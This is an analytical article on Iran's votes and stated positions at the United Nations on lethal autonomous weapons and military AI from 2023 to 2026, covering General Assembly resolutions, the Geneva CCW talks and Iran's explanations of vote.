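# Iran's positions on AI and autonomous weapons at the United Nations

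## The UN forums and Iran's voting record

Iran takes part in the United Nations debate on artificial intelligence and weapons mainly through its vote in the General Assembly in New York. Since 2023 the Assembly has passed resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), on military uses of AI more broadly, and on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. LAWS are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a legal definition. Iran abstained on the LAWS resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and on the 2025 resolution on military AI. The talks that could produce a treaty are held separately in Geneva, under a convention that Iran has not joined.

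### How a draft becomes a resolution

Drafts on weapons go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. All 193 UN members sit on it, so the same states vote on a draft twice, first in committee in late October and early November, then in the full Assembly some weeks later. One or more governments sponsor each draft. In 2025, Austria led on LAWS, and the Netherlands and South Korea led on military AI. The committee approved the first LAWS draft on 1 November 2023 and forwarded it with seven other texts on conventional weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The Assembly adopted it on 22 December.

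Each resolution has two vote totals, one from the committee and one from the Assembly. In November 2025 the committee approved the LAWS text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In December the Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Most of the difference is due to attendance, but Burundi switched from abstaining to voting against.

An abstention counts for neither side, so it cannot stop a text that has a majority. It records that a state withholds its support without opposing the text, which casting no vote, as 26 members did on LAWS in December 2023, does not. An abstention doesn't show the state's motive, which usually has to be found in an explanation of vote, a short statement of a delegation's reasons. Delegations give these before or after the vote, whichever way they vote. Egypt voted for the 2023 LAWS draft, then insisted in its explanation that an algorithm must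 not fully control decisions to kill or harm people.

Any delegation can also request a separate vote on a single paragraph, which the committee holds before it votes on the whole draft. Preambular paragraphs give the background and reasoning, and operative paragraphs contain the requests and decisions. According to the official United Nations record for 2023, Russia announced votes against the LAWS draft as a whole, two of its preambular paragraphs and two of its operative ones. The practice is common, and the committee's rapporteur, Ana Avila of Costa Rica, told the Assembly that delegations asked for 160 votes on proposals or parts of them in 2025.

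Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Iran, the United States and Russia as the states that requested votes on the 2025 draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It lists the same three states and Israel for the draft on military AI. Iran abstained on all eleven paragraphs of the LAWS draft that went to a separate vote, and on the draft as a whole.

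Iran objected more strongly to the resolution on military AI. The United Nations list of votes by state shows that Iran opposed four of the first thirteen paragraphs the committee voted on separately and abstained on the other nine. Only Russia joined it in opposing the third and tenth preambular paragraphs, while both Russia and the United States joined it in opposing operative paragraphs 7 and 8. Iran abstained on the text as a whole in the Assembly, so the headline total does not show its votes against individual paragraphs.

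None of these resolutions is legally binding. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on matters of this kind, even when a resolution uses the word "demands". Iran's legal duties would therefore be the same whether it voted yes or abstained. The Assembly can direct the UN's own work by commissioning reports, scheduling meetings and putting an item on the next year's agenda. Legal obligations for states require a treaty or protocol, and they apply to the states that join it.

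### Geneva, where Iran is an outsider

Such an instrument would most likely fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Any state that has joined the treaty (a "High Contracting Party") may propose a new protocol at any time, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

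Iran is not a High Contracting Party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated on 18 March 2025, lists it among the UN members outside the treaty. Iran had not signed the convention either, unlike Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam, which had signed but not ratified it. The convention had 128 parties at that date. In September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also referred to 128 states when he announced an agreement in the Geneva talks, which suggests but does not prove that no state had joined in between.

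Iran can therefore attend CCW meetings as an observer, but it cannot propose a protocol or take part in the parties' decisions. The parties decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any party can block a proposal by objecting, but an observer cannot. In the General Assembly in New York, by contrast, Iran has a full vote, but no single state can block a resolution.

Iran could still join the treaty. The period for signing closed long ago, but a state that never signed may accede by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General. Iran has not done so, though it repeatedly complains in its statements about where the world should discuss LAWS.

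Within the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles LAWS. In 2023 the parties told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, has revised a "rolling text" from session to session since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states supported the work.

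Berendsen announced on 5 September 2026 that all 128 states in the group had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The next step was the Seventh Review Conference, a full meeting of the treaty's parties, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. On the first day, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observer rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Iran has an interest in that dispute, at least where it concerns states outside the treaty, because its own participation depends on those rights.

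The conference ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The commitment was weaker than rights groups had wanted. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether the future measures will be legally binding. Any binding protocol would apply to Iran only if Iran chose to join it.

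### What the Assembly asked for

The texts on which Iran has voted are mild by the standards of disarmament diplomacy, and it helps to know how mild before turning to Iran's objections. (In a number such as 78/241, the first figure is the Assembly's annual session and the second is the resolution.)

In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular" through the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and affirmed that international law applies to these weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report a year later. The resolution neither prohibits the weapons nor calls for a treaty.

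In 2024, General Assembly resolution 79/62 on lethal autonomous weapons systems set up two days of open consultations in New York for 2025. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, presented these in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) as the first such talks to include all states. Iran abstained, although the consultations would let states outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons take part on equal terms.

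The Assembly came closest to asking for a treaty in resolution 80/57 on LAWS (2025). Its central request was for the CCW's High Contracting Parties, which do not include Iran, to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution also underlined the need for a comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach and encouraged further exchanges among states.

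**Resolution 79/239 (2024)**, on AI in the military domain, was the Assembly's first on military AI in general, a subject much wider than weapons that choose their own targets. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views and report on them.

**80/58, on AI in the military domain (2025).** The Assembly decided to convene informal exchanges in Geneva on that report. States are to discuss opportunities and challenges, existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps.

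In resolution 80/23 (2025), the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase meant to avoid implying that the Assembly accepts the weapons.

### The record

The totals below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. They are Assembly totals except in the last row.

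| Date | Text | Totals | Iran's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 78/241, LAWS | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | 79/62, LAWS | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 24 December 2024 | 79/239, military AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 1 December 2025 | 80/57, LAWS | 164–6–7 | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 80/58, military AI | 167–5–5 | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Not against; yes, abstention or no vote unconfirmed |
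| Autumn 2026 | LAWS draft, First Committee | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed |

The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine states that voted against resolution 80/23, and Iran is not one of them. Another 44 states abstained. Iran gave an explanation of vote on the draft in committee, but this does not show whether it voted yes or abstained, since delegations explain yes votes as readily as abstentions.

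The 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It leaves thirty UN members unaccounted for. A fourth abstention would fit Iran's pattern, but that is a guess without the state-by-state record. The result in the full Assembly is also unconfirmed.

Sources differ on the committee vote for the 2025 military AI text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166 votes in favour, whereas the UN's list and Reaching Critical Will both give 163.

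### Who abstains with Iran

Iran's vote on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has not changed, while other states have changed theirs. In 2023 Iran abstained along with China, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and the United States voted in favour.

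A year later the number of abstainers had grown to fifteen, and the membership of the group had changed. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all on or near Russia's western border, among the abstainers. Fiji and Nicaragua also joined the group, as did India, which had previously voted no. North Korea switched from abstaining to voting no, alongside Belarus and Russia. The United Arab Emirates, Niger and Madagascar switched to yes, and the United States again voted yes.

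In 2024 Iran, Israel and Ukraine cast the same vote on the same text, but this does not show that they shared any reasoning.

By December 2025 only seven abstainers remained: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. India, Romania and the three Baltic states had all backed the draft in committee the month before; the UN's list for that vote has no entry for Ukraine. The larger change was that the United States voted against after two years of support, as did Israel after two years of abstaining. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia also voted against. Iran abstained as before, which now put it closer to the majority than the United States.

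China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were the four states that abstained all three times. Iran is the only one of them outside the CCW. Unlike Iran, the other three can defend their interests in Geneva by blocking decisions, which is one reason Iran's abstentions may not mean the same as theirs.

The group's members also take different positions on the broader subject of military AI. Türkiye co-sponsored the 2025 draft, and China supported nearly all, if not all, of the paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. In the Assembly, Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, while Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Of the four states that abstained on LAWS every year, only Iran and Saudi Arabia also abstained in this vote.

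## Why Iran abstains on lethal autonomous weapons

Iran has explained its abstentions on lethal autonomous weapons to the First Committee at least twice, in November 2023 and November 2025. Both times it complained that the draft did not define the weapons and raised the question of which body should deal with them. It did not say in either explanation whether it wants a treaty, and it did not mention its own weapons.

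### The objections of 2023

Before the vote on 1 November 2023, Iran's delegate, Mr. Ghourbanpour, gave four reasons for abstaining, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). He first argued that the draft did not clearly define "lethal autonomous weapons" or the scope of the term.

He was right about that. The UN General Assembly used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the title of resolution 78/241 and in its request for states' views, wrote "autonomous weapons systems" almost everywhere else, and defined neither term. This was less clearly a reason to withhold support, because the Assembly was asking governments for their views, and a government can comment on a disputed term, including on how to define it. The experts in Geneva had not settled on a definition either. In March 2026, in the third year of their mandate, their Dutch chair still called the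 working characterization one of the "more firmly debated parts" of the text, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had just restored the word "identify" beside "select" and "engage", because some delegations regard identifying a target and selecting it as separate steps.

Ghourbanpour also objected to the sixth preambular paragraph, in which the Assembly noted a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies. He said that Iran supports human rights in principle but that they do not belong in any First Committee document, so his objection had little to do with LAWS in particular. It was also selective, since he did not mention the first preambular paragraph, in which the Assembly went further and affirmed that international human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

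His complaint about the seventh preambular paragraph was that it referred to an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States from participation". He did not name the event, and the paragraph covers four meetings, all held in 2023:

- a summit in February that the Netherlands hosted and South Korea co-organized
- a regional conference in Costa Rica, also in February
- a conference in Luxembourg in April
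- a regional conference in Trinidad and Tobago in September

Ghourbanpour discussed regional events in a separate sentence, arguing that they do not belong in a global document. That leaves the Dutch summit and the Luxembourg conference. The Dutch summit seems more likely, since its two organizers went on to sponsor the military AI resolutions, to which Iran objects more strongly. This is a guess, because Iran did not say which states the organizers had kept out or whether it was one of them.

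Iran's remaining objection is the hardest to match to the text. Ghourbanpour said that the Group of Governmental Experts "should focus on member States of the Convention", and that attempts to broaden its reach were inconsistent with the standards of multilateral diplomacy. But resolution 78/241 does not enlarge the group or change its mandate. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General, not the group, to collect views from all UN members and from scientists, industry and campaigners. Perhaps Iran, as a state outside the CCW, did not want a body in which it has no vote to produce rules for the whole world, but Ghourbanpour did not say so explicitly. Russia's delegate made nearly the opposite complaint, that the same draft would move the subject out of the expert group and into the United Nations.

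### What changed by 2025

In a speech on 4 November 2025, two days before the First Committee voted on that year's draft, Iran gave only two reasons for abstaining (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript).

Iran kept its complaint about the definition, and its delegate added that any attempt to widen the subject from lethal autonomous weapons to "the more general category of autonomous weapons" raises serious concerns. Iran gave no examples, but dropping the word "lethal" might bring in systems that attack equipment rather than people, such as a drone that homes in on a radar or a gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

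The concern fits the 2025 text. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes passages from it that refer mostly to "autonomous weapons systems", without "lethal". But the Assembly had used the same wording in 2023, so the problem Iran named had existed from the start.

Iran no longer raised its objections about human rights and the excluded states. The second preambular paragraph still contained human rights language, and Russia's delegate still objected to it. Iran abstained on that paragraph without saying why.

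In 2023, Iran argued that each topic belongs in its specialized forum and concluded that human rights should stay out of the resolution. In 2025, it applied the same principle to say that the expert group "remains the most appropriate forum" for LAWS, and it no longer asked the group to confine itself to CCW members. The two positions are compatible, since Iran could want the group to handle LAWS without wanting it to speak for states outside the CCW, but the emphasis moved from the group's limits to its suitability.

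Iran's abstention on operative paragraph 3 is therefore puzzling, because that paragraph calls on the CCW's parties to finish their work in the expert group, where Iran says the work belongs. Iran may have disliked the words "with a view to future negotiations" or the undefined term, but its explanation does not make the reason clear. The forum argument better fits the twelfth preambular paragraph, on the 2025 consultations in New York, and operative paragraph 4, which put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

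It is unclear which paragraphs Iran asked to have voted on separately. Reaching Critical Will does not say which of the three states requested which of the eleven votes, and Iran cited no paragraph numbers. Russia could have requested all eleven, since its delegate announced a position on each, with five votes against and six abstentions.

The record has gaps on either side of the 2025 speech. We have not confirmed whether Iran explained its 2024 abstention, so it may have dropped the human rights complaint a year earlier than the record shows. Iran's 2026 vote and any explanation of it are also unconfirmed. The 2026 text, which asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", received 163 votes in favour. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports five votes against and nine abstentions on 29 October. The five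 were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so Iran voted yes, abstained or did not vote.

### Where other states stand

Several governments share parts of Iran's argument but draw different conclusions from it.

Russia is the closest to Iran on which forum should handle LAWS, but differs the most in how openly it states its position. In 2023 its delegate called the expert group the "only and best forum" for LAWS. He also said that existing humanitarian law fully applies and needs no updating, and that Russia opposes any legally binding instrument or moratorium. He added that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. In 2025 Russia repeated most of this, and objected to letting campaigners, academics and companies take part on an equal footing with states. Iran has not put forward Russia's position on the law or a treaty in either of its two explanations,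 which leave unclear whether it wants a treaty.

A group of fifteen states led by Britain also wants to keep the subject in Geneva. Its members include Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Türkiye. They told the committee in 2025 that any negotiations must take place within the CCW and must not prejudge the nature of the outcome, which left both a treaty and voluntary rules possible. Poland and Türkiye abstained on the resolution, as Iran did, but Romania and the Baltic states, which had joined the same statement, voted for it. A preference for Geneva therefore does not by itself explain an abstention. The group also invited states that have not joined the CCW, which include Iran, to join it or, if they were not ready, to attend the talks as observers.

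The United States used a similar argument to justify voting no. It supports the expert group and said the 2025 draft went beyond what the CCW's parties had agreed. It also called the New York consultations "not helpful". In 2023, when it still voted for the resolution, it had already said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

Austria and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty but differ somewhat on how to get one. The campaign wants negotiations to start immediately "with all those who are willing to do so", which would prevent any single opponent from vetoing them. Austria has kept pursuing a treaty in both Geneva and New York. In October 2026 it joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing a new CCW protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven states wanted 25 days of negotiations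 in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end.

Austria proposed a treaty in the forum that Iran calls the most appropriate. If Iran objected only to the venue of Austria's initiative, this proposal should have satisfied it.

### Geneva and the Review Conference

It is hard to establish what Iran has said in the CCW talks. For the 2025 sessions of the expert group, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2025) lists only one statement, made jointly by several states. Iran may still have spoken, because the secretariat posts only the statements that delegations submit, as the chair told delegations in March 2026. He had also held separate consultations for observers that January, which gave states outside the treaty a way to comment on the text. No Iranian statement from the 2026 sessions is confirmed.

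After the expert group's agreement in September 2026, the Review Conference in November had to decide the next step. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed thirty days of negotiations over 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. A clear majority backed this proposal early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

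Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the wording then weakened. By Thursday evening the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text before delegates was that they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

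On 21 November, the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any party can later block a binding version. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003.

The only report of Iran's position at the conference is second-hand. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of an article in *The Guardian*, lists Iran with China, Ukraine and European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol", but does not quote Iran. The description is very loose, because the same summary lists Britain, France, Germany and Türkiye, all NATO members, among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. "Willingness" might mean that Iran called for a protocol, or only that it would not block one.

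Iran was an observer, so it may not have been in the room when the parties settled the wording. Løvold describes a closed-door meeting on the Friday. According to Bot Mutiny, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference chair on the last day because several non-member countries had been excluded from the negotiations. It is unconfirmed whether Iran was one of them. If it was, it was excluded from the decisive negotiations in the forum that it defends in New York.

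### Does Iran want a treaty?

The argument that Iran supports a legally binding instrument on LAWS rests partly on its membership in the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 states that has called for one. The bloc's statement is weak evidence of Iran's position, because delegations often accept points in a group text that they would not raise themselves. Iran's own explanations on LAWS are better evidence, and they contain no such call. In 2025 Iran expressed a preference for binding rules on military AI, but it was addressing uses other than LAWS.

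Iran's reported willingness in Geneva is consistent with the group statements. The 2026 committee vote is weaker evidence in the same direction, since Iran was not among the five states that opposed a call for negotiations. But a year earlier, Iran had abstained on the paragraph that looked forward to negotiations.

Iran has also passed up easy ways to show support. It could have voted for any of the first three resolutions and explained its reservations afterwards, as it did in 2023, when it voted for an ammunition resolution and put on record that the provisions were purely voluntary. States outside the CCW can also speak up, and at least a few have. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, of which 66 were parties to the convention.

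On this evidence, Iran probably does not oppose a treaty the way Russia does. But Iran's own words don't support the much stronger claim that it actively wants one. A direct statement in Iran's name on what a protocol should prohibit would support that claim.

### Procedure or drones

A more suspicious explanation is that Iran's complaints about definitions and forums are a pretext for protecting its drone programme. Iran builds and exports attack drones, including the Shahed-136, which Russia has used extensively against Ukraine. It therefore has a reason not to endorse limits that might one day apply to its drones.

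This shows that Iran has an interest, but not that the interest explains its vote. In its basic form, the Shahed-136 flies to coordinates that people set before launch, so it does not select its own target and would fall outside most definitions of LAWS. Having drones also does not predict how a state votes. The United States has one of the world's largest military drone fleets and has voted both ways. Because the texts were non-binding, abstaining did not protect any weapon from restrictions. At most, Iran avoided joining a political consensus that might later become law.

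Iran claims a broad freedom to arm itself, but has not made that claim about LAWS. Eleven days before the 2025 explanation, Hassan Rahimi Majd (2025), a counsellor at Iran's mission in New York, told the same committee that Article 51 of the UN Charter upholds every state's right to "acquire, manufacture, import, export, and retain conventional arms" for self-defence and security. He said that no multilateral process can restrict that right. He did not mention drones or autonomous weapons.

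Iran infers the freedom to make and export weapons from Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence against armed attack but does not mention making or exporting weapons. In the same speech, Rahimi Majd also limited that freedom for others, calling for a comprehensive arms embargo on Israel on the ground that international law forbids arms transfers to aggressors and occupying powers. But if Iran means what it said about multilateral processes, it would probably resist any LAWS rules that covered weapons it considers necessary for its defence.

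States that abstain for military reasons often say so. Cuba told the committee in both 2023 and 2025 that it could not give up landmines while the United States remained hostile to it, and Pakistan cited its long borders. Iran could have said something similar about autonomous weapons with little diplomatic harm, but it did not. This is some evidence that its stated reasons are sincere, although a government might be more willing to defend mines that everyone knows it has than systems it would rather not discuss.

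The strongest link between the procedural complaint and the drone programme is the concern Iran added in 2025, over whether to say "lethal autonomous weapons" or "autonomous weapons". The choice would decide how many existing systems a future treaty covers, so a state with a large drone industry has good reason to want the narrower term. Iran's explanation is consistent with that motive, but also with simply wanting the Assembly to stick to the subject in the title of its own resolution.

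Some of Iran's military interests may also favour stricter rules. According to Bot Mutiny, *The Guardian* reported that Israel and the United States had used AI-enabled targeting systems for strikes in Gaza and Iran. Such systems are not necessarily LAWS, since people may still approve each attack, but a country attacked with them has reason to want limits on what its adversaries may automate.

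## What rules Iran wants for military AI

Iran has been more specific about military AI in general than about autonomous weapons. It wants states to negotiate, by consensus at the United Nations, binding rules that limit AI to peaceful uses. It rejects "responsible application", the standard in the Dutch and South Korean resolutions. It also says it is too early to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applies to AI, although it accuses its adversaries of breaking that law.

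### The written proposals

In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems. Iran replied with six numbered points.

Iran began by writing that states and non-state actors are pursuing rival AI agendas "which cannot be left unregulated". It said governments must keep the authority to regulate because non-state actors have such a leading role. It was presumably referring mainly to technology companies, since it also asked for a balance between regulation and innovation.

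Iran did not say whether companies, academics or campaigners should have any part in the talks on military AI, but its position on cybersecurity gives some idea of its view. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Iran on 6 November 2025 welcomed the rule that outside organizations may join a new UN cybersecurity body only as consultants, and only if no state objects. The Assembly chose a more open format for military AI, inviting the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and industry to its 2026 meeting in Geneva. Iran abstained on the paragraph containing that invitation, while Argentina, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

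Iran also wants the rules to come from a "UN consensus-based framework", which it says would protect state sovereignty and less developed countries. It prefers "legally binding arrangements between Member States" to norms or political instruments. Iran had already taken this position on cybersecurity before the AI debate, complaining that states were giving too much weight to existing voluntary norms and too little to new obligations.

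But binding rules are hard to adopt by consensus. The United States told the committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Russia was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures" when states met in Geneva in June 2026. If consensus is required, either country could block the treaty that Iran says it prefers. Iran has not said whether it would accept a treaty without these countries, or voluntary rules that included them. Its six points also leave out what a treaty would prohibit in practice and how anyone would check compliance.

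### The objection to "responsible"

Iran objects to the term "responsible application" as too abstract for a field that needs exact terms. It argued that the term is subjective and would therefore "open the door to a politicized approach". In November 2025 it added that the notion reflects "a selective and restrictive tendency". Iran did not explain how the term would be abused, but it probably expects its adversaries to decide which armies are responsible and then use that decision to justify restrictions on Iran.

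The Dutch case for the term gives this worry some support, because it depends on who uses AI, and Iran would naturally ask which users count as the right ones. In *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the First Committee, the Dutch delegation said that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" and do the opposite "in the wrong hands". It concluded that states should design and use AI responsibly throughout its life cycle, in accordance with applicable international law.

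The sponsors answer that states should work this out together. The Netherlands told the committee it proposed a gradual approach with no fixed endpoint because some governments are ready to move quickly and others are still developing a national policy. South Korea called on states to "establish principles for its responsible use". Some of the vagueness is therefore deliberate, since it lets governments that disagree about the rules start discussing them. The word "responsible" is also more practical than "peaceful" because it can guide how an army uses AI during a war, for example how carefully officers must check a list of suggested targets.

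Mexico's position suggests that Iran's criticism is more than a pretext. Mexico voted for the 2025 draft but abstained on the third preambular paragraph, objecting that the sponsors had decided what "responsible" means before states had agreed on it. It also pointed to the inequality between countries that already use military AI and those that do not. Unlike Iran, Mexico wanted clearer language on human control over AI. Iran did not ask for human control over conventional military AI in either its written views or its November explanation.

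Iran has accepted the word "responsible" elsewhere. At the same meeting, the committee endorsed, without a vote, a permanent UN body for "advancing responsible State behaviour" in cyberspace. Iran raised no objection to that phrase and praised the new body as state-led and based on consensus. But Reaching Critical Will lists Iran as the only state to request a vote on a 2025 draft about "responsible behaviours" in outer space. Perhaps Iran accepts the word where it can veto how states interpret it.

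### What "peaceful" could mean for an army

Iran proposed replacing "responsible application" with "peaceful application" in any future instrument. It supports the "exclusively peaceful application" of AI and of technologies used in cyberspace and outer space. But it added that, under proper circumstances, "the military entities can peacefully benefit from AI dividends".

On a narrow reading of Iran's proposal, armed forces could use AI only for work that harms nobody, such as medical care, disaster relief or clearing mines. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is a precedent, since it reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes but allows soldiers to do scientific research there. This reading would bar all armed forces, including Iran's, from using AI to choose targets or guide weapons, and probably from using it for air defence. That is hard to reconcile with Iran's claim in October 2025 that no multilateral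 process can restrict its right to conventional arms for self-defence.

On a broader reading, "peaceful" means "not aggressive", so an army could use AI in any lawful act of self-defence. Governments have disagreed for decades over which of the two meanings applies in space. The broader one fits Iran's defence policy much better. But nearly every state that goes to war says it is defending itself, so if Iran means this, "peaceful" is no more exact than "responsible", and governments would argue over it in the same way.

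Iran knows from its nuclear programme how political the word "peaceful" can become. In its November speech it complained of a US-led disinformation campaign "portraying Iran's peaceful nuclear program as a threat". Nuclear programmes at least have inspectors and agreed rules on what material states must declare. Iran has not suggested anything similar for AI, which would be much harder to inspect because a hospital and an artillery unit can use the same software. Iran's criticism of "responsible" is reasonable, but "peaceful" has the same weakness unless Iran adopts the narrow meaning and says so.

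### The vote of 6 November 2025

Iran explained its abstention on the second military AI draft just before the committee voted. It said it would also vote against preambular paragraphs 3 and 10 and operative paragraphs 7 and 8, which contained the term "responsible application".

The table gives the totals for these four paragraphs as votes in favour, against and abstaining. The names are from the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), and the Assembly totals are from Reaching Critical Will.

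| Paragraph | First Committee | General Assembly | Voted against in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 3 | 148–2–7 | 149–2–7 | Iran, Russia |
| Preambular 10 | 147–2–8 | 147–2–8 | Iran, Russia |
| Operative 7 | 144–3–9 | 145–3–9 | Iran, Russia, United States |
| Operative 8 | 147–3–4 | 150–3–4 | Iran, Russia, United States |

Other delegations' statements partly confirm Iran's description of the text. Russia said that the third and tenth preambular paragraphs promote responsible use, which the sponsors define as human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. Mexico also identified the term in the third paragraph. Russia opposed operative paragraph 7 for a different reason than Iran, saying that it supports the participation of campaigners, academics and business. Iran might share that objection because it believes only states should regulate, but it cited only the terminology. Iran's statement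 is the only explanation that mentions the term in connection with operative paragraph 8.

Algeria's votes suggest that it also disliked these passages. It supported the draft as a whole, but abstained on all four paragraphs that Iran opposed and on only one other. It did not explain why. Iran only abstained on some other paragraphs, including those that affirmed the role of international law and set up the 2026 meeting.

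Russia shares Iran's objection to the term "responsible" but little of the rest of its position. It accused the sponsors of promoting "an exclusively Western approach" based on criteria unknown to humanitarian law. It also said that they exaggerate the risks, and repeated its argument that AI in weapons can reduce errors. That argument is hard to reconcile with Iran's position that AI should be used only for peaceful purposes. Russia also voted against the 2026 meeting, while Iran abstained. Russia said that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

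### Does existing law apply to AI?

Iran wrote that it is "premature to assert the full applicability" of international law, humanitarian law and human rights law to AI, and that the legal framework "might need adaptation". In November 2025 it repeated the claim and said a comprehensive study must come before any decision on whether the law needs further development. It compared AI with cybersecurity, saying that after 25 years of talks states still disagree about how international law applies there.

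The Assembly had claimed less than Iran suggested. In resolution 79/239, it affirmed that international law applies to the matters it governs, throughout the life cycle of military AI. A government can accept that and still think the law has gaps. Egypt voted for the 2025 draft but wanted stronger language, including respect for "the full applicability of international law" to military AI. Egypt therefore seems to have thought that the draft fell short of the claim Iran called premature.

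Of the seven delegations that explained their votes on the draft, only Iran openly questioned whether humanitarian law fully applies. India (2025) abstained on the two paragraphs about law because it rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict, but it stated that humanitarian law governs such conflict. The United States voted against both paragraphs and also objected only to human rights law. Russia said the sponsors had ignored its call to analyse how existing international frameworks apply.

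Yet Iran had relied on the same law earlier in the same speech. It called the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 "a grave breach of international law" and accused the United States of complicity in serious violations of humanitarian and human rights law through arms transfers to Israel. Two weeks before the speech, Rahimi Majd (2025) had described the attacks in *Statement by Iran (Islamic Republic of)* as acts of aggression that violated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

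The most charitable reading is that Iran thinks existing law binds states and commanders whatever tools they use, but does not yet settle every question about AI. A commander who deliberately bombs a school breaks the law whether an officer or a program proposed the target. It is less clear how thoroughly people must check a program's suggestions, or who is responsible for an error that nobody could have foreseen. Iran's references to "full" applicability and "adaptation" fit this reading. They also fit its wish for a treaty, because saying that existing law is sufficient would give opponents of new rules their best argument. Russia has used that argument against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

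This reading makes Iran's 2025 accusations consistent with its position on AI, because the legality of bombing another state's nuclear facilities does not depend on the software used to plan the attack. The reading is harder to sustain for the war that began on 28 February 2026, in which the United States reportedly used AI to help find targets. Iran can call such a strike unlawful only if humanitarian law already applies to it, before anyone has completed a study. The charitable reading allows that, but Iran has not said so clearly. A government accused of an unlawful strike could quote Iran's own words to argue that the law is unsettled.

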